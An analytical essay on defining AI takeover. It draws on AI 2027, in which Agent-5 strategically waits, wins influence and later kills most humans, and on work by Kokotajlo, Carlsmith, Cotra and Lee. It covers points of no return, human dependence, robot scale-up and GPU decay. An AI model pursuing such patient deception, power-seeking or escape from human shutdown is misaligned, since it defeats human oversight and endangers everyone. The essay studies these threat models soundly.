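A ruler who depends on people has a reason to stop depending on them. AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by a group of AI forecasters, describes in unusual detail how an AI might do this.

In one scenario set in December 2027, an AI called Agent-5 is advising cabinet members, members of Congress and military leaders in the United States. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but humans could probably still shut it down, so it gains influence through good advice and small favours instead. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in their notes to the scenario that Agent-5 would lose almost nothing by waiting a few years, whereas humans still have more physical power than it does, including nuclear weapons, and might stop it permanently. Its dependence on humans therefore forces it to be patient and polite.

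By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 is far better than the best humans in every field, yet it still needs them to build its factories. Workers who have lost their jobs come for the high pay, and Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to direct every detail of construction. In terms of the engineers' salaries above, this makes S much larger, because an inexperienced worker can now replace an experienced one. By the end of the year the factories are producing a million robots a month. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the robot economy at first relies on human mines and on goods from the rest of the economy, and later outgrows both. In late 2029 people realise they are obsolete, and in the middle of 2030 Agent-5's successor kills nearly all of them.

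AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The AI still needs people for roughly two years after that. But the chapter headed "Takeover" covers 2030, when the AI no longer needs anyone and starts killing people. Dating the takeover by that heading rather than by the loss of control puts it more than two years later.

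AI 2027 is useful mainly because it shows that an AI ruling through people it needs can be described step by step without contradiction. It isn't evidence that any of this will happen, and it compares guessing what such an AI would do to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Even in this scenario, it is debatable whether Agent-5 has command in 2028. It still has to ask permission for major decisions, and officials nearly always agree, so there is little evidence of what would happen if they refused. A short version of AI 2027 settles this by stating that the AI has captured the government so thoroughly that a shutdown is very unlikely, but real observers would have to work that out for themselves.

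In at least one historical case, a small force gained power through people it could not do without. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan, allied with Tlaxcala and other rival cities, and returned with a mostly local army to destroy the city. Cortés could not have won without the Tlaxcalans, but Spain ruled Mexico afterwards.

### Whether an AI would spare the people it needs

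An AI that would stop running without human workers has a strong reason not to kill all of them. This protects humanity from deliberate extinction while the dependence lasts, but it protects some people much more than others. The AI has a reason to keep an electrician alive, and probably her children too, since she might stop working if it harmed them. It has much less reason to protect people in a distant country whose work it doesn't use.

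Redwood Research's notes on fatalities, which their author calls low-effort and very speculative, estimate that about half of the people alive would die in expectation if misaligned AI systems took over, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. Killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. But a weaker AI might kill more people during the takeover, because it would find it harder to be sure of winning otherwise. This seriously weakens the hope that dependence would keep people safe, since the AI that most needs human workers may also face the greatest threat from everyone else.

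The people an AI kept alive would not be in charge just because it needed them. Slaveholders depended on the labour of the people they enslaved and had a financial reason to keep them alive, but this gave the enslaved people no say in running the plantation. The AI's workers would have a say only if they could in practice withhold their work.

Once the AI had enough robots, it would lose this reason to spare anyone. Redwood Research considers the growth of the AI's own industry the most likely cause of extinction, for example by boiling the oceans or using up whatever people need to live. Keeping people alive would probably slow that growth by less than a month, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough to save them. The notes give around a 70% chance that the AI would have such a preference and that it would be enough. A reader who commented on them thought there was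 at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little. The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that an AI would have a reason to want people dead, because any it left alive would be clever antagonists.

While the AI still needs people, they might try to bargain for their safety afterwards. They would face the same problem as the engineer deciding whether to trust the rival AI. The AI that needs them can promise them anything in return for their help, but they have no way to make it keep the promise once it no longer needs them.

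## The view that takeover is measured by what humans can no longer undo

If an AI breaks its promises once it no longer needs people, their last chance to prevent this is while it still needs them. For this reason, some people judge takeover by what humans can no longer undo. On one version of this view, a takeover dates from the moment it becomes irreversible, even if no AI is giving orders yet. On another, a takeover has occurred if humans have lost control, regardless of who or what took it.

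### The date when it is too late

Kokotajlo argued for the first version in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), several years before AI 2027 came out. His subject was career planning. Suppose someone expects AI systems to rule the world in 15 years and is considering a training course that will become useful in 12. If the last chance to prevent the takeover comes in year 10, the course will become useful two years too late, even though AI systems will not yet rule the world.

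In the obvious sense, a takeover has happened when AI systems are firmly in political control, order humans about and have a monopoly on violence. Kokotajlo thinks the date that matters is the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much. He describes three ways this point could come before such a takeover.

In one scenario, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals its developer intends. Other developers will soon build and release their own versions, and there is no time to talk them out of it. These systems might take years to conquer the world, but people can no longer prevent it. In another scenario, many weak, specialised AI systems drive economic growth. They improve faster than safety research does and make so much money that slowing them down is politically impossible.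 In the third, AI isn't good at much except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

No AI rules anyone in these examples, and the confined AI could not run for a day without its developer's power supply. The staff could shut it down, but this would not stop the other developers. This is a problem for the view that whoever can stop a system has the final say, because being able to stop one AI system does not give the staff control over AI as a whole.

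Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who made the same point about human extinction and the collapse of civilisation. Ord thinks that with a delayed catastrophe such as climate change, people should focus on the time when they can still act, which may be long before the damage arrives.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, whether or not the leader uses it. This is similar to irreversibility, because once an AI has such a lead, humans can't stop it if it decides to act. In the persuasion example, however, humans can no longer undo what has happened even though nobody has a decisive lead. The obedient automated economy might have one while people can still undo everything by telling it to stop.

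AI safety researchers have also looked for a threshold at which AI becomes "takeover-capable". In one online discussion, a participant asked why existing systems wouldn't already qualify under a proposed definition, and suggested counting only AI systems that themselves have more than a 25% chance of taking over. The takeover could involve human help or manipulation, as long as the AI systems held the power at the end. Under another proposal, AI is takeover-capable once plausible interventions in human institutions over a few months would no longer prevent a plausible takeover. An AI loose inside its developer's network wouldn't qualify if better security imposed from outside would defeat it.

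The second proposal is closer to a point of no return, but a lot depends on what counts as plausible. A critic asked what plausible intervention could keep China's chance of taking over below 25% for ever if no other country could build powerful AI, since China could build its own supply chains and put its data centres underground. The reply was that a delay should count as success. The percentage is also a problem because it is an estimate. If one adviser puts the chance at 20% and another at 30%, they will disagree about whether the AI has crossed the threshold, even if they agree about everything it can do.

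### A switch that nobody will use

People might lose the will to stop AI before they lose the means. One essayist calls this the soft point of no return, when people could still turn the systems off in theory but there is not enough geopolitical will left to do it. The essayist expects this to come before the hard point of no return and considers it about as difficult to recover from.

A reader objected that "point of no return" is an odd term if political will can return. China's leader might threaten war to stop superhuman AI. Voters who had lost their jobs might elect a government hostile to AI, or army officers might seize power and ban it. The essayist replied that the term was meant for a situation in which AI interests have captured so much that no independent will to govern remains, which is worse than a temporary lack of interest.

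That reply makes the idea coherent but hard to apply, just as it is hard to tell whether an unused veto could still be used. The will to restrict AI has not gone for good if politicians who want restrictions sometimes win elections, but it may have if they always lose or change their minds once they take office.

The reader who discussed this also mentioned GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew when it released GPT-5 and then brought back for paying users because people liked it. This is a small example of popularity undoing a shutdown, but weak evidence of anything irreversible, because OpenAI could have kept the model off and accepted the complaints.

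The soft version matters more for an AI that depends on human staff. As long as the AI needs its electricians, they have the means to stop it, so its control could become irreversible only if they lost the will to stop it or the ability to act together.

### The falling ball

Another critic argued that a point of no return doesn't exist until somebody specifies the available means of rescue. The critic gave the example of a 1-kilogram ball dropped from a height of 100 metres, which reaches the ground after about 4.5 seconds. When it becomes too late to catch the ball depends on what is available to catch it.

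After t seconds, the ball's momentum is 9.8t kilogram-metres per second. A net that can absorb 19.6 will catch the ball at any time in the first 2 seconds, and a net twice as strong will catch it in the first 4. The ball falls the same way in both cases, but the stronger net delays the point of no return by 2 seconds.

The critic thought a takeover would have a definite date but the point of no return would not. Humanity might have lost some of its influence over AI in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't put aside his other work to make AI safe, and some more when OpenAI launched. People can disagree about the date even within a single story. One reader of AI 2027 put the point of no return at the moment when Agent-5's predecessor escapes suspicion, which is before the scenario's own date of December 2027.

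In his essay, Kokotajlo tied the point of no return to a "we", meaning the people now trying to reduce the risk, and allowed that their influence might fade over several years. In reply to the critic, he agreed that the point of no return depends on some group's picture of the world, including what the group can do, and not only on the world itself. He measures the loss against the influence the group has now, so influence lost in 1960 doesn't count.

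The point of no return is useful to someone planning a career, who wants to know how long she has to act, but it works less well as a definition of takeover. A group with more money or better ideas would have a later point of no return, so the same AI would take over at different times for different people. The definition is also circular. We can say that it is too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground because we already know what hitting the ground is. Likewise, to say that it is too late to prevent a takeover, we need a separate account of what a takeover is.

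Irreversibility can still help to date a takeover, as long as we count only what humans could realistically undo. Another participant pointed out that if every physically possible action counts, there is almost never a point of no return, because someone could always type out the code of a friendly superintelligence. That possibility wouldn't help, because nobody knows what to type. A mass refusal to work might be similar, since everyone could physically do it but nobody knows how to bring it about.

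### Whether the remaining workers are a means of rescue

As long as an AI needs human labour, its workers look like a very strong net. The data centre with 1,000 technicians needs 700 of them at work, so 301 refusals would stop it. Suppose that 400 would really refuse if someone organised them. Suppose also that the AI installs enough robots each year to do the work of 100 technicians, but keeps all 1,000 people on the payroll. After t years it needs only 700 − 100t of them, and a refusal by r technicians stops the data centre only if

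$$r > 300 + 100t$$

At the start, 400 technicians could easily stop the AI by refusing to work. A year later it would take 401, so a refusal by 400 fails. The AI still needs 600 technicians at that point. If people have no other way to stop it, the point of no return comes in the first year, although the AI does not become independent until the seventh.

If organisers had won over another 250 technicians, 650 would refuse. That would still be enough after three years but not after four, so better organisation would delay the point of no return by three years without changing the AI. A secret ballot could also help if the technicians obey mainly because they expect everyone else to.

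The AI's remaining need for human labour can therefore save people only if enough of them would stop working before it can manage without them. Stopping the AI must also put humans back in charge. In Kokotajlo's example of the confined AI, a walkout at one developer would leave other developers free to carry on. If an AI runs people's food supply, like the one in the city, they may soon have to restart it.

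### Losing control without anyone taking it

The second version of the view starts from people instead of AI systems. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and add that the goals must not be a foregone conclusion. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, even though people want it to happen and it does every day. A lottery winner isn't in control either, because she couldn't win reliably.

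They list four requirements for being in control:

- Being able to set goals and change them. A government that can't agree on anything fails here, and so does one that can't abandon a plan that isn't working.
- A working control loop, which means noticing what is happening, deciding what to do and doing it, over and over again. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room.
- Enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call requisite variety. In 2014 the Swiss air force worked only in business hours, so it had to rely on France and Italy when an incident happened outside them.
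- Parts that work towards the same goals as the whole. If a delivery driver steals the parcels, he is in control of the truck but the company is not in control of its deliveries.

The list helps explain why an AI that depends on human labour might still not be under human control. Workers who can shut the AI down give people some capacity, which is the third requirement. People would also need to agree on what they want from the AI, notice when it is doing something else and reach a decision in time. And the workers would have to want the same thing as everyone else. Electricians who accept high pay from an AI to keep it running against their city's wishes are like the dishonest driver.

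Besides the court flooded with fake evidence, Chin and colleagues give another example of people losing control without any AI gaining it. Amazon's cloud business had an outage of more than 13 hours in December 2025, after an AI agent deleted and rebuilt a software environment. Amazon's customers lost control of services they relied on, and the agent gained nothing.

People can also lose control at one level and keep it at another. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. With enough lifeboats and a quick evacuation, most of the passengers might still have reached America, even though the ship was lost. People can also regain control, as when a driver recovers from a skid and finishes the journey.

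Humanity is the hardest case, because it has no central authority and no agreed list of goals. Chin and colleagues argue that it can still act as a whole, and give the ozone layer as an example. Scientists detected the damage, governments agreed to ban the chemicals causing it, and the layer is gradually recovering. Chin and colleagues expect that humanity would often lose this ability gradually, as people and institutions made many separate decisions to delegate to AI, each reasonable at the time. In extreme cases, the loss might be irreversible.

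### Too dependent to withdraw

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this kind of delegation could become permanent. Companies that let AI make decisions outpace their competitors, so the competitors have to do the same. At first the AI writes emails and handles administration. Later it supervises departments and runs supply chains that no person could manage, and keeping up with it takes still more AI. People lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually, people could still switch AI off, but doing so would cause enormous harm, like switching off the power grid. Armies face the same pressure, because a force without AI would lose to a force that had it.

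In this account, nobody seizes power, and what matters is how much humans depend on AI. By Emerson's definition, this dependence gives AI systems power over people, even if the systems depend on people just as much. An electrician may be able to shut down a data centre, but if the hospital treating her son relies on it, she has a strong reason not to.

In their position paper on gradual disempowerment, Jan Kulveit and colleagues give human labour a larger role. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need human participation. A state that relies on its citizens' taxes and military service has to keep them reasonably healthy and loyal. As AI takes over more of this work, the state has less reason to care what its citizens want, and their votes and purchases have less effect.

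If this is right, an AI's dependence on human workers does protect people, including those who never think of going on strike. But the protection weakens with every job that AI takes over, and it may become too weak to help long before AI has taken over every job. It also protects people more if their labour is still useful, so in the unplanned handover, electricians might keep some influence after accountants and translators had lost theirs.

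There is little evidence yet that people become unable to withdraw. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which people worked on fractions or reading questions with an AI assistant, which the researchers then took away without warning. In the fractions task, people who lost the assistant solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had it. The gap is large, but it doesn't show how quickly people could recover the skill if they had to.

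The payments company Klarna, another of their examples, did change course. It reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, and it slowed hiring. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and its chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting went too far and promised to rehire. Klarna could do this because plenty of people still knew how to do the job. A country where nobody had learned the job for twenty years would find it much harder. So Hendrycks and colleagues describe a process that could happen, but they seem too confident that each step makes the next one inevitable.

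### A lawful transfer of power

Nobody breaks the law in the unplanned handover, so some people would refuse to call it a takeover. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses such cases in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*. When Carlsmith published an earlier version of the essay, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, asked him whether one such case would count as a takeover.

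In Barnett's scenario, AI systems have legal rights and can hold office, and most humans regard them as people. Humans survive and thrive, but the AI systems gradually and lawfully acquire the vast majority of wealth, political power and social status. Most of these systems have alien goals. Many humans also upload their minds to computers and stop calling themselves human. Barnett asked whether this would be an AI takeover, and whether it would be a bad one.

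Carlsmith answered that an AI takeover is any outcome in which AI systems end up with most of the power or resources, not counting AI systems that descend directly from human minds. If the uploaded humans held only a small share of the power, Barnett's scenario would be a takeover, and humans would be disempowered even if they were doing well. On his account, a takeover is bad if the AI systems seriously violate norms of cooperation to achieve it, for example by using violence, or if the future has very little value. Barnett's AI systems had broken no laws, so whether their takeover was bad depended on what their strange goals would lead to.

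Carlsmith added that Barnett's question was pushing him towards focusing on uncooperative takeovers, and his later essay goes further in that direction. There he prefers the term "loss of control", because "takeover" suggests a single coordinated effort. He uses it for outcomes in which rogue AI systems, meaning those that seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended, end up as the dominant actors. If people voluntarily give AI systems enough power to run civilisation and the systems never go rogue, he doesn't count this as a loss of control, though he accepts that it could still be bad.

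Deciding when a transfer of control stops being voluntary is difficult. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who puts an AI general in charge of his army and has it invade another country. The general has not gone rogue, because the dictator intended the invasion. It has gone rogue if it refuses to give the army back when he asks. But suppose he never asks, because he knows his human officers have forgotten how to command. Then the dictator can't get his army back even though the general hasn't refused anything.

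Some people don't see a peaceful transfer as a problem. In another online discussion, one participant imagined silicon robots that behaved and felt exactly as humans do, and saw no more reason to worry if they became rich lawfully than if a group of humans did. Someone else replied that the people who create such systems are responsible for how they turn out, as guardians would be for a nursery of babies who were going to run the world.

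In a harder example from these debates, AI systems buy up farmland and put it to other uses until many people can't feed themselves. No AI has broken a law or used violence, but it would be strange to say that nobody had taken anything from these people. A definition of takeover that required illegality would therefore leave out some of the worst outcomes.

### Whether these definitions cover too much

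One objection to the second version is that it counts far too many things as losing control. Chin and colleagues write that the potential for loss of control, in their sense, has existed for a long time, and their examples include a skidding truck and a broken thermostat. They reply that one must always specify who has lost control and at what level. A skidding truck, for example, doesn't threaten humanity's ability to shape its future.

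That deals with the thermostat, but not with nuclear war. A war or a plague could leave humanity as a whole unable to set or achieve its goals without any AI being involved. Even if AI caused the disaster by accident, it might have no power afterwards. The second version is therefore a better account of human disempowerment than of takeover. Disempowerment may be what people should care about most, since losing the ability to shape their own future would be terrible for them whoever gained by it. But a word for AI systems gaining power is still useful, because preventing that may take different measures from preventing a war.

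Some writers object that humanity never had control of its future and so can't lose it. The objection has some force, since humanity has fought two world wars. But control can be partial, and humanity did manage to ban ozone-destroying chemicals. If people could sometimes change course and now never can, they have lost some control, even if they were bad at using it.

The first version can also include too much. In the persuasion example, the point of no return comes while AI is still weak, holds no office and could not run even a town council. The first version would count this as an AI takeover, but it seems clearer to say that a takeover has become unavoidable.

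In other cases, the first version leaves out too much. Germany controlled Norway from 1940 to 1945, even though Norwegians then got their country back. Similarly, an AI that ruled for thirty years before its workers brought it down would still have taken control. Irreversibility seems to be a better measure of how serious a takeover is than of whether one has happened, although some official definitions of loss of control require permanence.

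### How the five cases come out

| Case | Have humans passed the point of no return? | Has humanity lost control of its most important goals? |
|---|---|---|
| The escaped system | Probably not, unless nobody can stop it from growing | No, although its developer has lost control of it |
| The ruler with human staff | Only if the staff can't refuse together and nobody else can stop it | Yes, for goals that the ruler can block |
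| The ruler on one site | No, if people are able and willing to shut the site down | Yes, while its rule lasts |
| The obedient automated economy | No, as long as it would obey an order to stop | No, if people can still change its goals |
| The unplanned handover | Yes | Yes |

The two versions disagree most clearly about the AI ruler on one site. It can block people's goals now, but a single maintenance crew could end its rule tomorrow. On the first version, a takeover has happened only once that crew and everyone else who could stop the AI are unable or unwilling to act. On the second, people have already lost control, though they may be about to regain it.

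The ruler with human staff could move from "no" to "yes" in the first column without any visible event, for example when the AI finishes training enough replacements for its staff.

The obedient automated economy gets the most favourable result. If it does what people tell it, they may have more control over their future than today. The risk is that the answers in both columns depend on it continuing to obey.

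The unplanned handover is the clearest case of takeover on both versions of this view, because people can't take the decisions back. Even if the AI systems keep them comfortable, people fail the first of the four requirements because they can no longer change the systems' goals. The handover is also a takeover on Carlsmith's earlier definition, as long as AI systems hold most of the power. On his later definition it isn't a loss of control, because none of the systems sought power. It would become a loss of control if the systems began to stop people who tried to take the decisions back.

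## How many people AI systems need, and how long they could run without them

The examples so far gave an AI 1,000 technicians or three days of fuel to keep the sums easy, but the real numbers could change the answers. An AI that needs tens of millions of people on every continent can't easily watch or replace them all, whereas one that needs a few thousand might house them in a single town. How long the AI could run after they left also helps determine which side has to give way first.

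### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

At one end of the scale are AI systems that need no people. Planned Obsolescence counts AI systems as self-sufficient only if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human had died. An AI that could keep the same million copies running for five centuries would be independent of humans, but it wouldn't meet this definition because it couldn't make more.

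An AI system running without people would first have to keep the power on. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, power lines and data centers, repairing equipment at first and eventually replacing it. The AI could add some copies without new hardware by writing more efficient code or by training a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). Once those savings ran out, it would need more chips to run more copies. To supply them, robots would have to do everything from mining quartz to putting up the buildings.

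Growth would then cause shortages, so the AI would have to find new materials and sources of power. It would also have to cope with heat and pollution from its factories, and it might have to prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the sun and can damage power grids. Cotra thinks all this would take science well beyond what humans know today.

Cotra's definition depends on what AI systems are doing as well as what they could do, so AI doesn't meet it in her example where people still run the power plants. She sees this as an advantage, because she expects companies that make AI and chips to automate their own work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about what will happen.

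The definition may still be hard to apply. Cotra expects a period when nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient, because robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and it isn't clear how replaceable those people are.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

A later post in Planned Obsolescence divides the scale more finely. Cotra asks how much an industry's output would fall if humans stopped working in it. In farming the answer is 100%, as it was in the year 1000, because tractors don't plough by themselves. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce at least some output alone. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would slow the industry more than losing the humans, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the humans left. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner can at best agree with all of the computer's moves.

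She applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything that goes into making and running AI, including the chips, the factories, the companies that equip the factories, and the power stations. Adequacy in AI production is slightly weaker than self-sufficiency. Suppose there are a million chips, 90,000 wear out each year, and machines working alone can make 1,000 a year. Production is adequate because it is above zero, but the AI population is still shrinking.

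Production supremacy is a far higher threshold than both. At that point, human help would be worth less than the food needed to keep the helpers alive. Cotra thinks every country would by then rely wholly on an automated military, and that AI systems could easily take over the world if they tried. She places this "well past the point of barely self-sufficient AI". Anyone who waited for production supremacy before worrying about takeover could therefore start worrying years after AI systems had taken control.

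### Ten years or fifty

In a 2026 conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra said she thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, put his median at fifty, and thought there was a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen. These numbers are guesses. Lee called his view a strong intuition from years of writing about robots and self-driving cars, and Cotra based hers on expecting software and physical work to be automated in parallel.

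Lee has learned from experience that machines spread slowly even after they work. Six years earlier, he had watched small robots from a company called Starship deliver lunches at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no obvious breakthrough. Waymo's self-driving software could handle about 99% of situations ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long the rest would take. Lee thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

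They also disagreed about what holds today's robots back. Lee pointed to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, a harder task for a robot than dancing. Cotra suspected that robots have worse brains than bodies, and wondered whether somebody could build an excellent hand for $100 million if there were a reason to. Lee later conceded that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

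His argument about repair was better. A prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is no use to a business, even if its hands are very dexterous.

Lee also worried about tacit knowledge, which skilled people have but haven't written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on what those workers do because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee wasn't sure it would be profitable, since a chip plant might not run much faster without its staff. Cotra said the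 gain would come from building more plants, because AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make.

TSMC's own figures partly support each of them. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 products using 305 different technologies, so there is a lot to know. But its staff registered 656,387 trade secrets internally between 2013 and 2025, so an AI with access to the company's files might start with far more than textbooks. The company gives awards for the best entries, though, so the total partly reflects how keen staff are to submit them. It also leaves out anything that nobody thought to write down.

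Finally, they disagreed about how the last few percent of each job would get done. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a task with a specialised machine and hire someone for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot arm or unloading a self-driving truck. This is often cheaper than buying a humanoid robot. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn many physical tasks at around the same time, much as language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions together.

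Lee's point is about cost, so it is weaker when applied to an AI that wants to stay in power. A company keeps the human helper because she is cheaper than a robot, but an AI ruler worried that she would refuse to work might pay ten times as much for the robot.

Lee and Cotra's disagreement probably depends mainly on how much AI speeds up research. Lee's examples come from ordinary companies with human engineers. If AI systems become much better than people at inventing things, those companies' slow progress won't be a good guide. Cotra thinks such systems might even skip robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines. If AI systems don't become that inventive, Lee's past overestimates of robots are a good reason to trust his caution now.

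### Thousands or tens of millions

Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agreed. They disagreed about a later stage, when millions of robots do most of the physical work and people only fill the gaps. Cotra asked whether thousands of people might then be enough. Lee said no, and thought the number could be in the millions or even the hundreds of millions.

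He argued partly from geography. Forests, telephone poles and the crawl spaces that hold fibre-optic cables are as scattered as the mines he mentioned, and any of them might need a person for the 1% of the work that the robots can't do. He also argued against small numbers. If an AI needed only a thousand human bodies, it wouldn't need humans at all, because it could use a thousand bad robots and replace each one when it broke.

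Geography sets a minimum number of sites, and the number of people depends on how often each site needs someone there. Suppose 50,000 sites each need one person present at all times. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes about five people per site, or 250,000 in total. If each site needs only a weekly visit, a travelling crew could cover several sites and the total would be much lower. But getting down to a few thousand people would mean closing most of the sites.

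The skills an AI needs from people matter as well as how many people it needs. Lee thought that an AI might be able to direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything. The AI would still need as many workers, but almost anyone could do the work. This is why it took little to keep the engineers loyal in the earlier example.

### The people who do the work now

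There is no official count of the workers that AI depends on, but there are figures for some of their industries. TSMC had 76,907 employees at the end of 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TPE:2330)* (2026). ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, has 44,027, according to Stock Analysis. Data centres need few people once they are running. Google expects 200 permanent jobs for 500 megawatts in Kansas City, and at that rate 10 gigawatts of data centres would employ 4,000 people.

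Electricity generation, transmission, distribution and storage employ 22.6 million people, according to an International Energy Agency figure reported in Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast*. That is nearly 200 times the staff of TSMC and ASML combined. The whole energy sector employed 76 million people in 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy employment has surged, but growing skills shortages threaten future momentum*.

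Most of these people's work doesn't serve AI. Many of them don't keep existing power stations running, because solar power accounts for half of the jobs that the IEA says the electricity sector has added since 2019, and much of the work in solar is building new capacity. If AI used 2% of the world's electricity, a proportional share of the workforce would be about 450,000 people. But the workforce can't be divided in proportion to electricity use. The control room that keeps a data centre supplied also supplies the city around it, and it would need more than 2% of its operators even if it supplied only the data centre.

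So the guess of tens of millions seems reasonable as a count of everyone in the industries that AI now relies on, but it is probably far too high as an estimate of the fewest people who could keep some AI running. An AI in charge of the world could build power stations next to its data centres, and it wouldn't need TSMC to make chips for cars and telephones. But its workers would need farmers, doctors and builders, and the figures above don't include them.

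### Robots to replace them

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robot arms. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but it started from almost nothing, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Production of robot arms, which do plenty of useful work, takes about eight years to double.

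Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became capable of most manual jobs at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. They estimate that each robot needs six reducers of one kind and four of another, and that current world output would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. They think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. These figures assume ordinary human managers and leave out most of the effect of robots building other robots, so a very capable AI might do better.

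These rates don't say how many robots would be working at any one time. If factories make $R$ robots a year and each lasts $L$ years before it breaks for good, the number in use levels off at

$$N = R \times L$$

If factories made 3 million robots a year and each lasted ten years, the workforce would grow to 30 million. If each lasted only a week and nobody could repair it, there would never be more than about 58,000 in use. Extending a robot's working life from a week to ten years therefore multiplies the workforce by 520, which would be very hard to achieve by building more factories. This supports Lee's emphasis on repair.

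The forecasts also depend on how many people AI needs. If it needs 100 million robot bodies to replace them, factories making 10 million a year would take ten years, even if the robots never broke, which fits Lee's guess for this stage. If it needs only 5 million, the same factories could make them in six months, and Cotra's ten years looks much more achievable. In the meantime, the robot industry would itself need people. Denain and Rivière think factories making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 workers to build and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run.

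### How fast an unrepaired cluster would decay

Suppose that all the technicians leave a data centre but the power stays on. If a fraction $f$ of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share left after $t$ years is

$$(1-f)^t$$

The usual value for $f$ is 9%, which leaves 0.91⁵, or about 62%, of the chips after five years. Half would be gone after a little over seven years.

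The 9% comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Those 220 interruptions equal 1.3% of the number of GPUs, or about 9% over a year. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* makes this extrapolation and adds that GPUs probably fail more often after their first year.

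However, an interruption doesn't always mean that a chip has died. If restarting fixed the same share of Meta's failures as it did in the two studies that *Leto* cites (22.7% and 73%), between 70% and 88% of the chips would be left after five years. *From Detection to Recovery* reports 17 failures in 55 days on Lablup's cluster of 504 newer GPUs. At least 10 of them were of kinds that Nvidia lists as fixable by restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server.

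The best evidence on permanent chip failure comes from *DumpsterCluster*, in which Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested second-hand GPUs that data centres had retired, discarded the weak ones and ran a cluster of 128 for a year. Resets fixed 50 of the 58 incidents. The team had to replace eight parts: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. That is a yearly failure rate of 0.8% for GPUs, although one failure among 128 is weak evidence of the true rate.

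| Assumed failure rate | Per year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU in 128, as in the second-hand cluster | 0.8% | 96% | 92% |
| GPU and memory interruptions in Meta's run, all treated as permanent | 9% | 62% | 39% |
| One failure per 50,000 hours of GPU use | 16% | 42% | 17% |
| 2% a month, IBM's lower figure | 22% | 30% | 9% |
| 5% a month, IBM's higher figure | 46% | 5% | Under 1% |

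The third row uses the rate in Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, which seems to count all 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's run as GPU failures, since dividing the total GPU hours by 419 gives almost exactly 50,000 hours. The IBM figures cited in *ReviveMoE* cover hardware failures generally, including many that the vendor could repair. The last three rows are therefore too pessimistic about the chips themselves.

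They may be more accurate for whole servers. Each server in the second-hand cluster held eight GPUs, so if the five failed processors were in five different servers and nobody replaced them, up to 40 of the 128 GPUs could have become unusable even though they still worked. Failed GPUs cause a similar problem, because a model that needs all eight GPUs in a server can't use a server with only seven working. If 62% of GPUs survive five years and fail independently, the chance that all eight in a given server survive is 0.62⁸, or about 2%.

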